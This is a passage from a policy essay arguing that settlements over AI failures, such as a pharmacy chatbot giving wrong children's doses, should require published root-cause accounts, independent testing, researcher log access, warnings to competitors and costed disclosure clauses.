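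Keeping old logs also puts users' privacy at risk. Parents tell a pharmacy chatbot about their children's illnesses, and removing names doesn't always stop a reader from recognising a family. In the Rite Aid and Character.AI cases, regulators had good reasons to want photos or chats destroyed. Instead of destroying the records immediately, the company could let researchers study them in a secure facility, where they could take out counts but no conversations, and then delete everything after a fixed period.

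Adding noise to the data, as Meta does, is cheaper but can hide small numbers. If the true count is 12 errors and the noise can move it by 20 in either direction, nobody can tell whether the repair worked perfectly or made the product much worse. The reviewer needs the exact count, even if the company adds noise to other published figures.

### Telling other developers

A technical finding on a regulator's website may never reach the small company that has the same fault. The settling company should therefore send a short warning and a test to its software suppliers and known competitors. The FTC already does something similar for customers. For example, it prescribed the wording of Workado's email. A warning shares the answers to the five questions with people who can use them, though it doesn't answer any of the questions itself.

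Sending competitors a warning would cost very little. The best argument against it is that they would soon ignore a stream of legalistic warnings, and a regulator that settles with one company usually can't make the others respond. A warning is more likely to get attention if it includes a test an engineer can run in an hour. A company that ignored such a test would also find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

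The OSHA press releases made neighbouring workplaces safer without any sign of technical learning, so the case for sending a test rests on argument.

### Would a company sign?

Companies may refuse these terms and go to trial, and then the public could wait years and learn less. In the earlier bargaining example, a company would pay up to $34 million to avoid a trial, and the agency would accept as little as $28 million. Suppose a trial wouldn't reveal the cause of the failure, and publishing it would cost the company $3 million in extra lawsuits. The company would then pay the agency up to $31 million, so they could still settle. If publication cost more than $6 million, they could settle only if the agency accepted less money in return for the information.

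Meta's settlement shows that a large company will sometimes accept targets and an outside reviewer if it doesn't have to admit anything, but we can't tell from one case how often that would work. The Seton Hall law professor Kathleen Boozang points out in the Daily Journal that banks and medical-device makers fear losing licences or government contracts, while consumer technology companies have less to lose. A regulator would probably get better terms from a company that sells AI to hospitals than from one that sells a chatbot to the public.

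Some details shouldn't be public. Gallo and colleagues note that concerns about trade secrets usually keep monitors' reports from being published, and Meta's settlement let the company mark information as confidential. But developers seldom need source code to learn from a failure. The pharmacy chain could explain that its software separated dose tables from the lines stating the strength without revealing how it built anything else. The regulator should require the reviewer to decide what to redact and give a public reason for each redaction, with a judge to settle disputes.

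Attackers are a more serious concern. If a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison when a request is worded a certain way, publishing that wording would help poisoners until every developer had fixed the fault. The company could warn other developers privately at once, publish a general description after 90 days, and release the exact wording only when it no longer works. The dosing fault doesn't need this delay, because nobody gains by getting the wrong dose for a child.

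Most agencies also have too few engineers to write good technical terms. Settling companies can pay for outside experts, but agency staff still have to choose the experts and spot loopholes in the measures. Publishing draft measures for comment, as the FTC does with its proposed orders, would help. Imana and colleagues identified several of the flaws in Meta's targets from the published terms, and might have done so before the targets took effect if they had been asked.

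The last general objection is that a later administration may cancel the order, as the FTC did with Rytr's. A court order is harder to cancel than one an agency can withdraw by itself, and ending Meta's housing settlement early required the court's approval. But court control can also make it harder for an agency to tighten an order. For example, a lawyer for Meta has argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

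A court can't protect the release of information if the order doesn't require publication. It is safest to publish the cause of the failure, the test questions and the first results early, because later officials can't withdraw them.

### The drug-dose chatbot, settled again

The pharmacy chain's original settlement had it pay $2 million, stop misrepresenting its accuracy and run a "comprehensive safety programme". A regulator could keep the payment and replace the programme with these clauses:

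> Within 90 days, the Company and the agency will publish an agreed account of why the chatbot gave wrong doses. An independent engineer, whom the court appoints and the Company pays, will write the first draft and publish any remaining disagreement. The Company does not admit that it broke the law. The engineer will test the old and new versions on the 40,000 logged questions and on 2,000 new ones from pharmacists whom the Company did not choose. The engineer will publish the new questions and, for each version, the number of wrong doses and the number of safe questions it refused. Every three months for five years, an outside pharmacist will check 2,000 random answers about children's doses and publish the number of errors. If a wrong dose puts someone in hospital, the Company will publish an account within 15 days of learning of it, without identifying the patient. The Company will keep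 the old version and its logged answers for five years, with names removed, and then delete the logs. Researchers whom the engineer approves may study both in a secure facility and publish counts, but not conversations. Within seven days of confirming the cause, the Company will send its software suppliers and known competitors a one-page description of the fault and ten test questions, and the agency will publish the same page. The engineer and the pharmacist will file every public report with the court. The engineer may redact details that would identify a patient or reveal source code, but must give a reason for each redaction. The Company will tell the parents who received wrong doses and pay for any resulting injuries.

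| Clause | Questions it answers | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What happened, and why | Mostly argument. The Uber and Cruise cases show that engineers' accounts explain more than settlements do, but not that rivals use them |
| Before and after | How often, what changed, and whether it works | Evidence from one case, Meta's, where outsiders confirmed that a measured repair worked in part |
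| Later errors | How often, and whether the repair lasts | Argument, though NHTSA's crash data show that publication is practical |
| Logs | Lets outsiders check all five | Some evidence that outsiders find faults; argument that access to logs would help them find more |
| Warning | None; it spreads the answers | Argument, with some evidence that companies react to publicity |
| Public file | None; it keeps the answers public | Legal precedent: courts kept the HSBC and AIG reports closed, while Apple's went into a public file |
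| Compensation | None; it reduces the reason for silence | Argument from the economics of disclosure |

These clauses needn't cost much. If a pharmacist takes three minutes to check one answer, checking both versions' answers to all 42,000 questions would take 4,200 hours, and the checks over the following five years would take another 2,000. At $80 an hour, that comes to $496,000. Adding 400 hours of an engineer's time at $250 an hour would bring the total to $596,000, excluding the secure facility and any compensation.

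If the chain refused to pay the $600,000 on top of the $2 million penalty, the regulator could take it out of the penalty. The chain would still pay $2 million in total, so the deterrent would be about as strong, and other developers would learn how to find the fault.
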